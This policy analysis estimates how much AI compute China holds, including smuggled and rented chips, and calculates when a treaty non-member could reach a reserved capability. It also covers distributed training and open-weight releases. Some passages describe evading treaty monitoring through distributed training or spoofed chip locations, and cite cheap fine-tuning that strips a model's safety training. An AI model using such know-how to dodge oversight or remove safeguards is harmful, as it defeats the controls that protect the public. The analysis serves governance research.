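ChinaTalk estimates that smugglers brought about 452,000 H100-equivalents into China, most of them in 2024 and 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 193,500 to 1.35 million. The 2025 figure comes from a simulation that draws values for the uncertain inputs 200,000 times, and a single event can shift it considerably. News of an alleged scheme to sell China $2.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips through the server maker Supermicro raised the median for that year from 240,000 to 312,000. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites a similar total of more than 450,000 chips for 2024 and 2025.

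Trade records offer a partial check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, treats the gap as a possible sign of smuggling. This comparison covers only one route, but Kondi (2026), in *Covert Compute*, used Chinese government records and company data to trace others, including purchases by universities.

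The electricity that servers need can also show that their declared destination is implausible. In the Supermicro case, a Bangkok company reportedly received about $2.5 billion worth of servers. Grunewald (2026) points out in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that these servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity in Thailand, which has only a few hundred.

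Inspecting the chips in person should settle the matter, but even that has given conflicting results. When Nvidia audited Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rented chips to Chinese firms, it found about 86,000 of the 136,000 chips that the company had reportedly imported. Nvidia later said that it had identified substantially all of them after visiting more warehouses, and Megaspeed denies smuggling. In December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified to the Senate without giving the number of diverted chips, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*

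Chips could also report their location. In one design, a chip exchanges signals with servers in known places, and the response times show roughly where it is. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) explain that this fails if someone extracts the chip's secret key and uses it to fake the responses. They prefer to register chips at the factory and monitor them from then on. A treaty could require this of every new chip, which should make smuggling harder than it is under export controls, but the requirement would not affect chips already smuggled.

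### Rented chips

Chinese companies also train and run models over the internet on chips in other countries. ChinaTalk estimates that they have access to about 1.03 million H100-equivalents this way (range 600,000 to 1.8 million). This is its largest and least certain figure. The four big American cloud companies would not disclose how much of their compute serves Chinese customers, so ChinaTalk used tender documents and reports about individual data centres, many in Southeast Asia, and added an allowance for sites it had missed.

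These chips seem more useful for large training runs than ChinaTalk suggests. ChinaTalk doubts their usefulness because signals take time to travel between China and the data centre, but the engineers' distance matters little if all the chips in a run are in one building.

Governments could measure rented access by requiring cloud companies to identify their customers and report heavy use, and they can also block it. On 16 November 2026 the United States prohibited China from renting large quantities of chips that it is barred from buying, and began to require licences for exports of AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. Under the MIRI draft, non-members could still rent chips in member states, but inspectors would monitor how the chips were used. Rented compute is therefore a threat mainly where the host country also stays outside the treaty or fails to enforce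 it.

### The supply chain and worn-out chips

Few non-members could replace the chips that a treaty denied them. Nvidia designs most AI chips but does not manufacture them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors. It prints their smallest features with extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML builds. An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory placed beside the processor to supply it with data quickly. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States dominate that market.

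The MIRI Technical Governance Team argues that if the United States, China and their close allies all joined the treaty, no outside country could produce state-of-the-art AI hardware. Non-members would have to rely on the chips they already had, and that stock would shrink as chips broke down and became obsolete. Scher and colleagues put the useful life of an AI chip at a few years.

Chip failures alone would not protect a monopoly for long. If a tenth of the chips failed each year, half would still work after six and a half years. If the compute needed for a given result fell tenfold each year, as Ho estimates, the surviving nine tenths could do nine times as much after one year as the full stock could at the start. Even if a quarter of the chips failed each year, the rest could do more than the full stock had done, as long as the compute needed fell by more than a quarter a year. Denying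 non-members new chips slows them down, but better methods can easily outweigh the loss of old chips.

### What China has managed to build

China is the only likely non-member with a substantial AI chip industry. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies have supplied about 904,000 H100-equivalents, more than three quarters of them from Huawei. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million chips in 2026, equal to about 880,000 H100s, compared with 23 million H100-equivalents from Nvidia. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) puts the gap at roughly 25-fold.

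Huawei has not reached even this output with Chinese parts alone. A teardown of the Ascend 910C, its leading chip in 2025, found processors from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its stockpile of foreign parts in 2026. About half of Huawei's chips that year will use slower memory, because China makes so little high-bandwidth memory. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, its output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. Export controls also keep the most advanced lithography machines out of China, and Epoch AI does not expect Chinese substitutes until after 2030.

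One per cent of Nvidia's 2026 output is 230,000 H100-equivalents, enough for about 3.6 × 10^27 FLOP in a year. That is more than three times Forethought's threshold, so China could have far fewer chips than a joint body supplied by Nvidia and still have enough for a reserved training run.

Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia shows how outsiders can check such estimates. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, studied satellite images for Epoch AI. They counted and measured the cooling units on each building, since almost all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. They excluded some buildings that had too little cooling for dense AI hardware. Four others had enough for 286 megawatts of computing equipment. Cottier and Bye concluded that three of the four were running, based on signs such as water vapour above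 a cooling tower and blurred fan blades.

They then used Huawei's sales at the time each building opened to estimate which chips were inside. This gave 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent range of 36,000 to 141,000. Horinger is probably one of the largest AI data centres in China, but has only about 7 per cent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will grow to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028. At its present size and 50 per cent use, it could complete a run of 10^27 FLOP in about nine months.

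### How the estimate changes if China stays outside

| China's source of compute | H100-equivalents | 90 per cent range | Main check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | Sales records and company filings |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1.35 million | Trade records, electricity use, inspections |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | Company reports, teardowns, satellite images |
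| Rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million | Customer records of cloud companies |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 million to 4.8 million | |

A second ChinaTalk estimate, based on the needs of Chinese AI companies rather than on chip supplies, also came to the equivalent of about 2.8 million H100s. If the countries that host the rented chips joined the treaty and cut China off, about 1.8 million would remain. A Chinese government speech, cited by a ChinaTalk reader, put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. If the speech counted 16-bit operations, that equals about 1.6 million H100s, which is close to ChinaTalk's 1.8 million. Neither figure includes most of Huawei's output for 2026, and ChinaTalk does not subtract chips that have worn out.

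If China joins the treaty, the main threat is a hidden cluster of perhaps 1,000 to 10,000 chips. If it stays out, it doesn't need to hide its chips. If it could then put a tenth of its 1.8 million H100-equivalents into one project, that project would have 18 to 180 times as many chips as the hidden cluster, enough to reach 10^27 FLOP in about four months. At Ho's rate of tenfold algorithmic progress per year, the hidden cluster would need between one and a little over two years of progress to make up the difference.

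If China stayed out of the treaty, non-members would also have a chip supplier that the treaty does not control. For now, China has few chips to spare. Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, reported in September that Huawei had put off selling its AI chips abroad, though that could change as its production grows. Forethought's plan starts without China, so the larger estimate is the better one for assessing a monopoly of that kind.

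### Training one model at many sites

A limit on the size of unmonitored clusters works best if developers have to train each model on a single cluster. Distributed training splits the work across several sites, so a developer may not need one large data centre.

In ordinary training, each group of chips processes different text, calculates how the model's parameters should change, and combines its answer with those of the other groups before starting the next step. This requires fast connections, and data centres use links of 400 gigabits a second or more. DiLoCo, a method that Douillard and colleagues introduced in 2023, gives each site its own copy of the model. The sites train separately for many steps, average their changes, and continue from the result. If they exchange updates every 50 steps instead of every step, they send about a fiftieth as much data, and compression reduces it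 further. Rahman (2026) writes in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that less than 100 megabits a second could in theory be enough, which a home internet connection can provide.

Decoupled DiLoCo, a later version that Douillard and colleagues published in 2026, lets a run continue when some hardware fails and allows different kinds of chips to work together. That would suit a non-member with a mixture of old, smuggled and home-made chips. States could also link large sites. Rahman cites a 2025 study by Sevilla and Troynikov that found it technically feasible to connect 23 large data centres over 4,800 kilometres of fibre.

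The largest distributed run that Rahman uses to test the theory is Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model from 2026. The chips that trained it spent 94.5 per cent of the time computing rather than waiting for data, and its developers compressed the updates 146-fold with negligible loss of quality. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so a model of that size would need about 6 × 10^23 FLOP at the usual ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. That is close to the MIRI limit but more than a thousand times below Forethought's.

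For larger runs, the evidence comes from Rahman's simulation, which extrapolates from smaller experiments. Waiting longer between updates reduces useful compute by about 2 to 10 per cent, and compression reduces it by about 1 per cent. The main loss occurs because copies of the model drift apart as they train on different text, so their average is worse than a model trained in one place. This leaves between 15 and 90 per cent of the compute useful, depending on the size of the model and the number of sites. Rahman estimates that reaching 10^25 FLOP over slow connections costs about three times as much as in one data centre. That might deter a company, but probably not a government that badly wants the result.

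In their survey, Kryś and colleagues (2025) warn that distributed training could spread dangerous capabilities and make harmful models harder to shut down. Distributed training also makes any estimate that counts only large data centres less reliable. The 200,000 chips in the earlier example would together supply about 3 × 10^27 FLOP a year. A single developer could never gather them all, and would lose much of their compute if it did, but a small fraction of that compute would be enough to exceed a limit of 10^24 FLOP.

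### Limiting memory as well as speed

Rahman proposes limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters as well as their speed. During training, the chips must hold the model's parameters and other working data, so a cluster's memory limits the size of the model it can train. Chips differ in their ratio of memory to speed, so a limit on speed alone would allow slow clusters that can hold a large model. The current MIRI draft therefore also requires monitoring for any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory, the amount in 16 H100s.

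With less memory, each site has to train a smaller model. Adding sites then helps less and less, because a small model gains little from more text. A developer could split a larger model across several sites, but the sites would have to exchange data much more often. This would slow the training and give investigators more internet traffic to look for. Rahman concludes that the memory limit would make evasion much harder, though not impossible. If the limit proved too weak, Barnett suggests a lower limit on cluster size, help from internet providers in spotting suspicious traffic, or a search by intelligence agencies.

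These measures depend on governments that are willing to enforce them. A non-member state could ignore the memory limit and train in data centres as large as its chip supply allowed.

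## Calculating when a non-member could reach the reserved capability

Better methods lower the compute a capability requires, and a non-member may be adding chips at the same time. A short calculation gives the date when the non-member would have enough compute to reach the capability.

Let *R* be the compute that the capability requires today, and *C* the compute that the non-member could put into one training run. If methods improve by a factor of *g* each year, the requirement after *t* years is *R* / *g*^*t*. If the non-member's compute grows by a factor of *h* each year, it will by then have *C* × *h*^*t*. The two are equal when

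*t* = ln(*R* / *C*) / (ln *g* + ln *h*).

The top of the fraction is the gap the non-member must close, and the bottom is how much of it closes each year. Both are logarithms because progress compounds, so a tenfold yearly gain closes a thousandfold gap in three years. If the non-member's stock of chips stays the same, *h* is 1 and ln *h* is zero. If chips fail and nobody replaces them, *h* is below 1 and the wait gets longer. If *g* × *h* is 1 or less, the non-member never reaches the capability.

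### A target for 2026

Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4, from 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. That is probably more compute than a frontier model requires in 2026. In December Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP each to train. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), these included some that advanced the frontier, and some took far less.

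Anthropic's strongest models may be exceptions to "most" and have used more, as Vladimir Nesov pointed out in a discussion of the disclosure in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). Nesov guesses that one of them, Fable 5.0, took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and that newer methods would cut the requirement roughly threefold. That also gives 10^26, so the table below uses it as the main target and keeps the older figure for comparison. The table assumes a year-long training run on a constant number of H100s at 50 per cent use.

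| Non-member's chips | Compute required today | Years at 1.5 times a year | Years at 3 times a year | Years at 10 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10^26 FLOP | 14.8 | 5.4 | 2.6 |
| 16 | 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 18.7 | 6.9 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 10^26 FLOP | 4.6 | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| 1,000 | 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 8.5 | 3.1 | 1.5 |
| 10,000 | 10^26 FLOP | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 2.8 | 1.1 | 0.5 |

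These figures illustrate the arithmetic and do not forecast what any country will do. The zeros mean that a state with 10,000 H100s already has enough hardware. It could perform 10^26 FLOP in under eight months, and a tenth of China's stock could do it in about two weeks. Such a state may not know how to train a model as efficiently as Anthropic does.

A treaty would presumably reserve capabilities beyond those already on sale, so its real target would be higher. Each tenfold increase in the target adds 5.7 years at the slowest rate in the table, 2.1 years at the middle rate and one year at the fastest. A state with 10,000 chips would therefore take as long to reach a capability that needs 10^27 FLOP, Forethought's threshold, as a state with 1,000 chips would take to reach one that needs 10^26.

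The table shows the years until training starts, so the time spent training must be added. A full year of training is not always the best choice, because a developer who starts early is stuck with the methods of that date. Epoch AI uses this kind of trade-off to estimate how long training runs can usefully last. With a fixed stock of chips, the run length that delivers the model soonest is 1 / ln *g* years, which is about eleven months at a threefold yearly gain and five months at a tenfold one. Choosing this length over a full year makes only a small difference: at the tenfold rate, the 16-chip cluster would finish a 10^26-class model after 3.4 years instead of 3.6.

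### How far to trust the inputs

An error in *R* or *C* adds or removes a fixed number of years, while an error in the rate of progress lengthens or shortens the whole wait proportionally. The rate is therefore the most important input for a small cluster that starts far behind, but the compute required matters just as much for a large state that already has nearly enough.

Nobody outside the companies knows that requirement well. AI laboratories usually keep their training compute secret for competitive reasons, and McCandlish accepted that disclosing Anthropic's would have a downside. Even the disclosed figure is ambiguous. backslashN reports a clarification that it includes post-training, but Nesov notes that whether the operations used 8-bit or 16-bit numbers is unstated. Nesov also suspects that some of the cheaper Claude models learned partly from a larger one. If so, a non-member without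 the larger model would need more compute than the cheaper model's training run took.

A more basic difficulty is that a treaty is meant to limit dangerous capabilities, but the figures measure model performance. Pilz and colleagues distinguish a model's performance, such as how well it predicts text, from its capabilities, the real-world problems it can solve. Performance improves smoothly with compute, but a capability can appear abruptly, as the ability to add three-digit numbers did in language models. Developers may also overlook a dangerous capability until the model is in wide use. Scher and colleagues concede that nobody knows what scale of training would produce particularly dangerous AI. An assessor could easily be wrong about *R* by a factor of ten, which would shift the estimated date by one or two years at the faster rates.

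The formula also assumes that the non-member gets the improved methods, which developers may keep secret. In 2019 OpenAI published the design, data and algorithms of GPT-2, but in 2023 it released almost no such information about GPT-4. When METR, an outside evaluator, studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

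Secrecy can delay a non-member by a fixed amount or by an amount that grows each year. Anthropic believes that it trains models more efficiently than its competitors do. If a non-member's methods start out a third as efficient as the members' but then improve threefold a year like everyone else's, it reaches the reserved capability one year late. If its methods also improve more slowly, it falls further behind each year. The historical rates already reflect some secrecy, since many of the latecomers that set records for low compute never saw the leaders' training methods.

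### Small clusters and the cost of experiments

Many improvements are worth less on a small cluster. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) sorts past advances by whether they help at every scale or only with a lot of compute. Josephson's team added several advances to a small version of GPT-2 with 165 million parameters and measured how much more compute the unimproved model would need to predict text equally well. Together, three advances that work at any scale gave a 3.5-fold gain. Multi-query attention, a memory-saving method useful in large models, gave no gain in training. Drawing on the literature, the team estimated that advances that depend on scale, above all the Transformer, give developers with enough compute a gain of 10- to 50-fold or more.

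The evidence is thin because the team tested only one model size, held the data fixed and left out post-training. But the conclusion agrees with the studies of scale in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. It suggests a single value of *g* is too simple for a small cluster, because methods that work only at large scale stop helping as the requirement falls towards what the cluster can do.

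Suppose the requirement falls tenfold in the first year, from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP, and then by 2.2 times a year, the rate measured on small models with better data. A 16-chip cluster would reach the target after 5.7 years rather than 2.6. The slowdown would matter much less to a state with 1,000 chips, because the requirement has to fall only to 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

*My picture of the present in AI* attributes perhaps 60 to 80 per cent of AI progress to algorithms, but there is disagreement over how much compute the experiments behind them require. Josephson argues that the biggest advances look unpromising in small tests, so developers with little compute will miss them. Tom Davidson of Forethought replies that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that progress has not slowed even though few organisations can afford the largest runs. Josephson answers that a "small" experiment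 at a leading laboratory now uses dozens or hundreds of H100s.

By that account, an exempt cluster of 16 chips is too small for serious research, but a hidden cluster of 1,000 could run several useful experiments at once. Chips running experiments, however, are unavailable for the final run. If a non-member does its own research and has only a tenth of its yearly compute left for the final run, the wait grows by 2.1 years if the yearly gain is threefold and by one year if it is tenfold. If it can use other people's discoveries, it avoids most of this delay.

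The next table starts from a state with 1,000 chips and a target of 10^26 FLOP, and changes one assumption at a time. The last row combines the three changes that delay the state most.

| Assumption | Years at 3 times a year | Years at 10 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| The target needs 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 3.1 | 1.5 |
| A tenth of the compute is left for the final run | 3.8 | 1.8 |
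| The state starts with methods three times less efficient | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| A tenth of the chips fail each year | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| The state doubles its compute each year | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 8-bit numbers double the speed of the chips | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| Higher target, a tenth of the compute and worse methods together | 6.2 | 3.0 |

No single change delays the date by much more than two years, and all three together still leave it within about six years. Slower progress delays it more. With a 1.5-fold yearly gain, the starting case takes 4.6 years and the last row takes 16.9. Chip failures also matter more when progress is slow. If a tenth of the chips fail each year, a 16-chip cluster needs 19.9 years instead of 14.8 with a 1.5-fold yearly gain, but only about seven months longer with a threefold gain.

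### Keeping the lead while losing control of a capability

The formula doesn't account for what the joint body does in the meantime. Pilz and colleagues account for this by combining hardware prices and algorithms in one function, *p* = *f_c*(*i*), which gives the performance *p* that an investment of *i* dollars buys. On a graph with investment on the horizontal axis, efficiency gains move the curve left (the access effect) and up (the performance effect).

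Image recognition shows how strong the access effect can be. Training a program to reach 93 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. In the basic model, every developer's spending stays constant and all developers get the same improvements. When Pilz and colleagues relax both assumptions, the leader's advantage grows.

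An invention can produce more of one effect than the other. Epoch AI expected the main innovations in DeepSeek-V3 to improve even the largest training runs, which gives leaders a reason to spend more. Distillation, by contrast, mostly produces an access effect.

Suppose a dangerous capability requires 5 × 10^26 FLOP with today's methods, and the joint body has just reached it. A non-member has 1,000 chips and never gets more. Both sides become three times more efficient each year. The table multiplies each side's compute by the efficiency gained since the start, so every figure is in FLOP at the starting level of efficiency.

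| Year | Non-member | Joint body with constant compute | Joint body that triples its compute each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^26 |
| 1 | 4.7 × 10^25 | 1.5 × 10^27 | 4.5 × 10^27 |
| 2 | 1.4 × 10^26 | 4.5 × 10^27 | 4.1 × 10^28 |
| 3 | 4.3 × 10^26 | 1.4 × 10^28 | 3.6 × 10^29 |
| 4 | 1.3 × 10^27 | 4.1 × 10^28 | 3.3 × 10^30 |

The non-member crosses the danger level just after the third year, whatever the joint body does, so the monopoly loses control of the capability even though it keeps or extends its lead in compute. By the fourth year, a joint body that keeps its compute constant still has 32 times as much as the non-member, and one that triples it each year has about 2,600 times as much.

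A yearly tripling is slower than recent growth. Epoch AI finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, expects the largest data centre to go from more than 20 GPT-4-scale runs a month in late 2025 to more than 225 by the end of 2027, which is over threefold a year. But such growth can't continue indefinitely, and a lead in compute overstates the lead in capability. If each tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount of capability, the growing joint body starts one and a half of these increments ahead and is about three and a half ahead after four years.

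The leader may also be further ahead than its released models show. Anthropic's loss curve includes three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) notes that the November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the strongest model the company had released, so a non-member that matched Fable 5.2 would still be behind.

If the joint body kept its first model for safety reasons and built nothing better, it would also lose its lead, and the non-member in the example would match that model after 3.1 years.

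Arguments about a treaty's durability often switch between whether its members would keep their lead and whether others could reach the reserved capability. Plan A, a proposed verified agreement between the United States and China, relies on about 99 per cent of AI compute being in large data centres that governments can declare. According to Rodriguez and Cox's summary, a covert project using smuggled chips could not keep pace with the open ones. That may well be true, but backslashN's worry is that such a project could reach the capability even if it stayed behind. As backslashN describes it, Plan A would let developers publish better algorithms because inspectors would watch every cluster large enough to exploit them, but Anthropic's disclosure suggests that much smaller clusters may soon be enough. Nesov answers that this depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need.

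Pilz and colleagues observe that in zero-sum contests such as high-speed trading, even a slight lead can bring most of the reward. But a group that already has a dangerous capability keeps it, even if a rival has 2,600 times as much compute.

### Who does the research

MIRI's writings contain two claims about erosion that seem to conflict. Some critics of its proposed halt object that countries outside the treaty could carry on. The MIRI Technical Governance Team replies that better algorithms there might eventually cancel out members' compute advantage, but that this would take "many years of research by a compute-poor rogue state". Scher and colleagues, from the same team, defend a ban on research by warning that if algorithms improve threefold each year, "widespread consumer computers would eventually become dangerous".

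A home computer with a tenth of an H100's speed could perform about 1.6 × 10^21 FLOP in a year. By the formula, it could reach today's 10^26 FLOP target after ten years at a threefold yearly gain, or in less than five at a tenfold one. A state with 1,000 chips would get there in under two years at either rate, which is well short of "many years".

The two claims are compatible because they concern different researchers. The warning about home computers applies if companies and universities everywhere keep improving AI and their results spread. The reassurance applies to one state with few chips working largely alone, while members stop their own research and forbid their citizens to help. So *g* is the rate for the whole field in the first case and the rate that state can achieve in the second.

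If "many years" means ten, a lone state with 1,000 chips would take that long to reach 10^26 FLOP only if it improved its methods by less than about 20 per cent a year. MIRI is mainly concerned with superintelligence, which may require much more. If superintelligence took 10^28 FLOP with today's methods, the state could make its methods up to 1.9 times as efficient each year and still need ten years. The claim that a lone state would need many years is therefore plausible for a distant goal and a poor country, but not for a capability close to today's frontier or a state with 10,000 chips.

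Even a poor country could, by luck, discover a much more efficient algorithm. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the compute required 7.2-fold, or about two years' progress at the usual rate. For a state that improves by only 1.5 times a year, the same invention would equal almost five years' progress. The Technical Governance Team also warns that so few people can advance frontier AI that even a handful of emigrants would make a large difference. AI may make up for some of the missing staff, since McCandlish expects progress to speed up as AI takes over more of the research on algorithms, but the experiments would still need chips.

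Estimates by Scher and colleagues from 2025 provide a rough check on the other case, in which nobody restrains the countries outside. They estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If China paused too but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next country would probably need a couple of years. These are times to match the frontier of the day, not to build superintelligence, and they are much closer to the faster columns of the tables than to "many years".

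A treaty monopoly falls between the two cases. Under MIRI's halt, members would stop looking for better methods, leaving few new ones for outsiders to obtain, whereas a monopoly's joint body would keep finding them, perhaps faster than the field does now. Non-members would progress at the lone state's pace only as long as the joint body kept those discoveries secret.

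## Allowing for open-weight models

The calculation so far assumes that a non-member trains its model from scratch. A non-member can instead download an open-weight model and get the result of a large training run without the chips or time needed to do the training itself.

### What a download provides

A downloaded model is ready to run. Barnett estimates that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, while running it takes only a few. The parameters of the top open models take up about 1 terabyte, so they would fit in the 1,280 gigabytes of memory on 16 H100s, the largest cluster that the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored.

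Some newer models are bigger. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters and would take up 1.4 TB even at four bits per parameter. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) reports that Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips to run it. That is too many for an exempt cluster, but a company, a university or a small state could easily assemble them. Weaker models need far less hardware. In 2025 Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched frontier models from a year or less earlier.

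A non-member can also fine-tune a model it has downloaded, which means training it a little more on chosen examples to change its behaviour. It doesn't have to repeat the original training. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, an open model from January 2026, took 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train, which would take sixteen H100s 23 years at 50 per cent use.

Fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards cheaply. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment in which ten examples and less than $0.20 were enough to undo the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that customers could fine-tune over the internet. So closed models can have the same weakness, but their owners can watch for abuse and withdraw access. Teaching a model a dangerous skill it lacks takes more work than removing its refusals. The MIRI draft's separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training is meant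 to prevent people from adding such skills.

Finally, a non-member can use the model for AI research. Barnett is especially concerned about models that can automate such research, because they could speed up algorithmic progress through inference alone. A state with few researchers of its own would then have a higher *g*, the yearly gain in efficiency in the formula for the catch-up date.

### How far open models trail the frontier

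Epoch AI combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2026 it found that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, slightly more than the three months it had measured the previous October. Moonshot's open Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6 when it came out in April 2026, below the 153.5 that Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had scored the previous November.

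*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives more recent figures, based on an Artificial Analysis index. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, 64 days after Anthropic released an equally good closed model, Claude Fable 5.1. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, came out on 1 December and was 175 days behind.

The UK's AI Security Institute tested the cyber ability of GLM-5.2, an open model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. In July, it reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that leading open models were four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with six to ten months for those released between January and September 2025. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gave Epoch AI's estimate for the next version, GLM-5.3.

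| Measure | Open model | Closed model it matched | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General capability, average since January 2026 | Several | Several | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| General capability | Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1, September 2026 | 2 months | Raschka |
| Short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 months | AISI |
| Long simulated cyberattacks | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Just under 7 months | AISI |
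| Index of cyber tests | GLM-5.3 | Closed frontier of the time | 6 to 7 months | Barry |

AISI's two results differ because the short tasks each test a single skill, such as finding a flaw in a program, while the main simulated attack also requires a model to plan and keep going. That attack has 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. When a model stalls, AISI cannot tell which ability it lacks. AISI treats the simulation results as weaker evidence because it has only a few simulations. The simulations also have no active defenders.

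Open models may do better on tests than in practice. When Kimi K3 appeared, Fortune (2026) reported that analysts had not expected such a powerful Chinese model until early 2027. But Mowshowitz argues in *On Kimi K3* that the model overperforms on benchmarks, and that its preliminary score on Epoch AI's index was exactly on the existing trend for Chinese models.

The lag also depends on when it is measured, because it is shortest on the day an open model is released and grows until a better open model appears. By 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind instead of 64. All these figures count from the day a closed model became public, and Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

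A lag of only a few months can still mean a large difference in ability. CAISI, the US government's counterpart to AISI, judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable than the strongest closed U.S. models" at cyber tasks. In April 2026, AISI saw some of the largest jumps in cyber ability it had recorded, from Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It warned that its July figures did not predict how soon open models would match those two models.

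Four to seven months is a reasonable estimate of how long open models take to match a capability that a closed model already has. A treaty could lengthen that time. In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Ho argues that developers of open models have roughly a tenth of the leaders' compute and keep up partly by copying the leaders' methods and training on their models' outputs. These developers would find it harder to keep up with a joint body that kept its methods and its models' outputs to itself.

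### Why a release cannot be undone

Barnett calls the release of a catastrophically dangerous model "almost impossible" to reverse. Thousands of people may download the parameters, and each can make more copies. If the developer had shared the model with only a few groups, the authorities might stop it from spreading further, but they could not verify that nobody had made another copy.

Verifying that a model had been deleted would be difficult even if it had never left its developer. Ordinary training puts copies on many chips and saves many intermediate versions. Inspectors could demand tamper-proof logs, but someone might still extract the parameters by measuring physical signals from the hardware. The developer could do this more easily than an outsider. A state that deleted a dangerous model therefore could not prove to a rival that it had done so.

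Once such a model exists, limits on training no longer contain it, and governments have to control inference. Barnett describes two ways to do this. Inspectors could look for forbidden work, such as weapons design or AI research, or check that chips run only approved models. Either method would have to cover every cluster that can hold the model. A limit on training can exempt the 12,500 clusters in the earlier example because they could not train a frontier model soon, but each could run a 1 TB model on the day it was released.

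After a model's weights are released, the chip shortage would still limit how much a non-member could do with its copy. So hardware controls would remain useful against a rival state that wants to run AI on a large scale, even when they have become nearly useless against a small group.

Barnett concludes that avoiding dangerous models altogether would cost far less than containing them, and would let people keep running existing models freely. This favours a halt over a monopoly, because a monopoly's members would have to guard the joint body's dangerous models for as long as the treaty lasted.

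### Before and after a dangerous release

Open models can be added to the formula for catching up. Let *B* be the compute that it would take today to reproduce the best open model. A non-member that starts from this model still has to supply the rest, *R* − *B*, and with a constant stock of chips it has enough compute after

*t* = ln((*R* − *B*) / *C*) / ln *g*

years. As before, *R* is the compute that the reserved capability requires today and *C* is what the non-member can put into one run. The table assumes that *R* is 10^26 FLOP and a run lasts a year.

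| Share of the required training already in the open model | 16 chips, 3 times a year | 16 chips, 10 times a year | 1,000 chips, 3 times a year | 1,000 chips, 10 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.4 years | 2.6 years | 1.7 years | 0.8 years |
| 10 per cent | 5.4 | 2.6 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| 50 per cent | 4.8 | 2.3 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| 90 per cent | 3.4 | 1.6 | 0 | 0 |
| 99 per cent | 1.3 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
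| All | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

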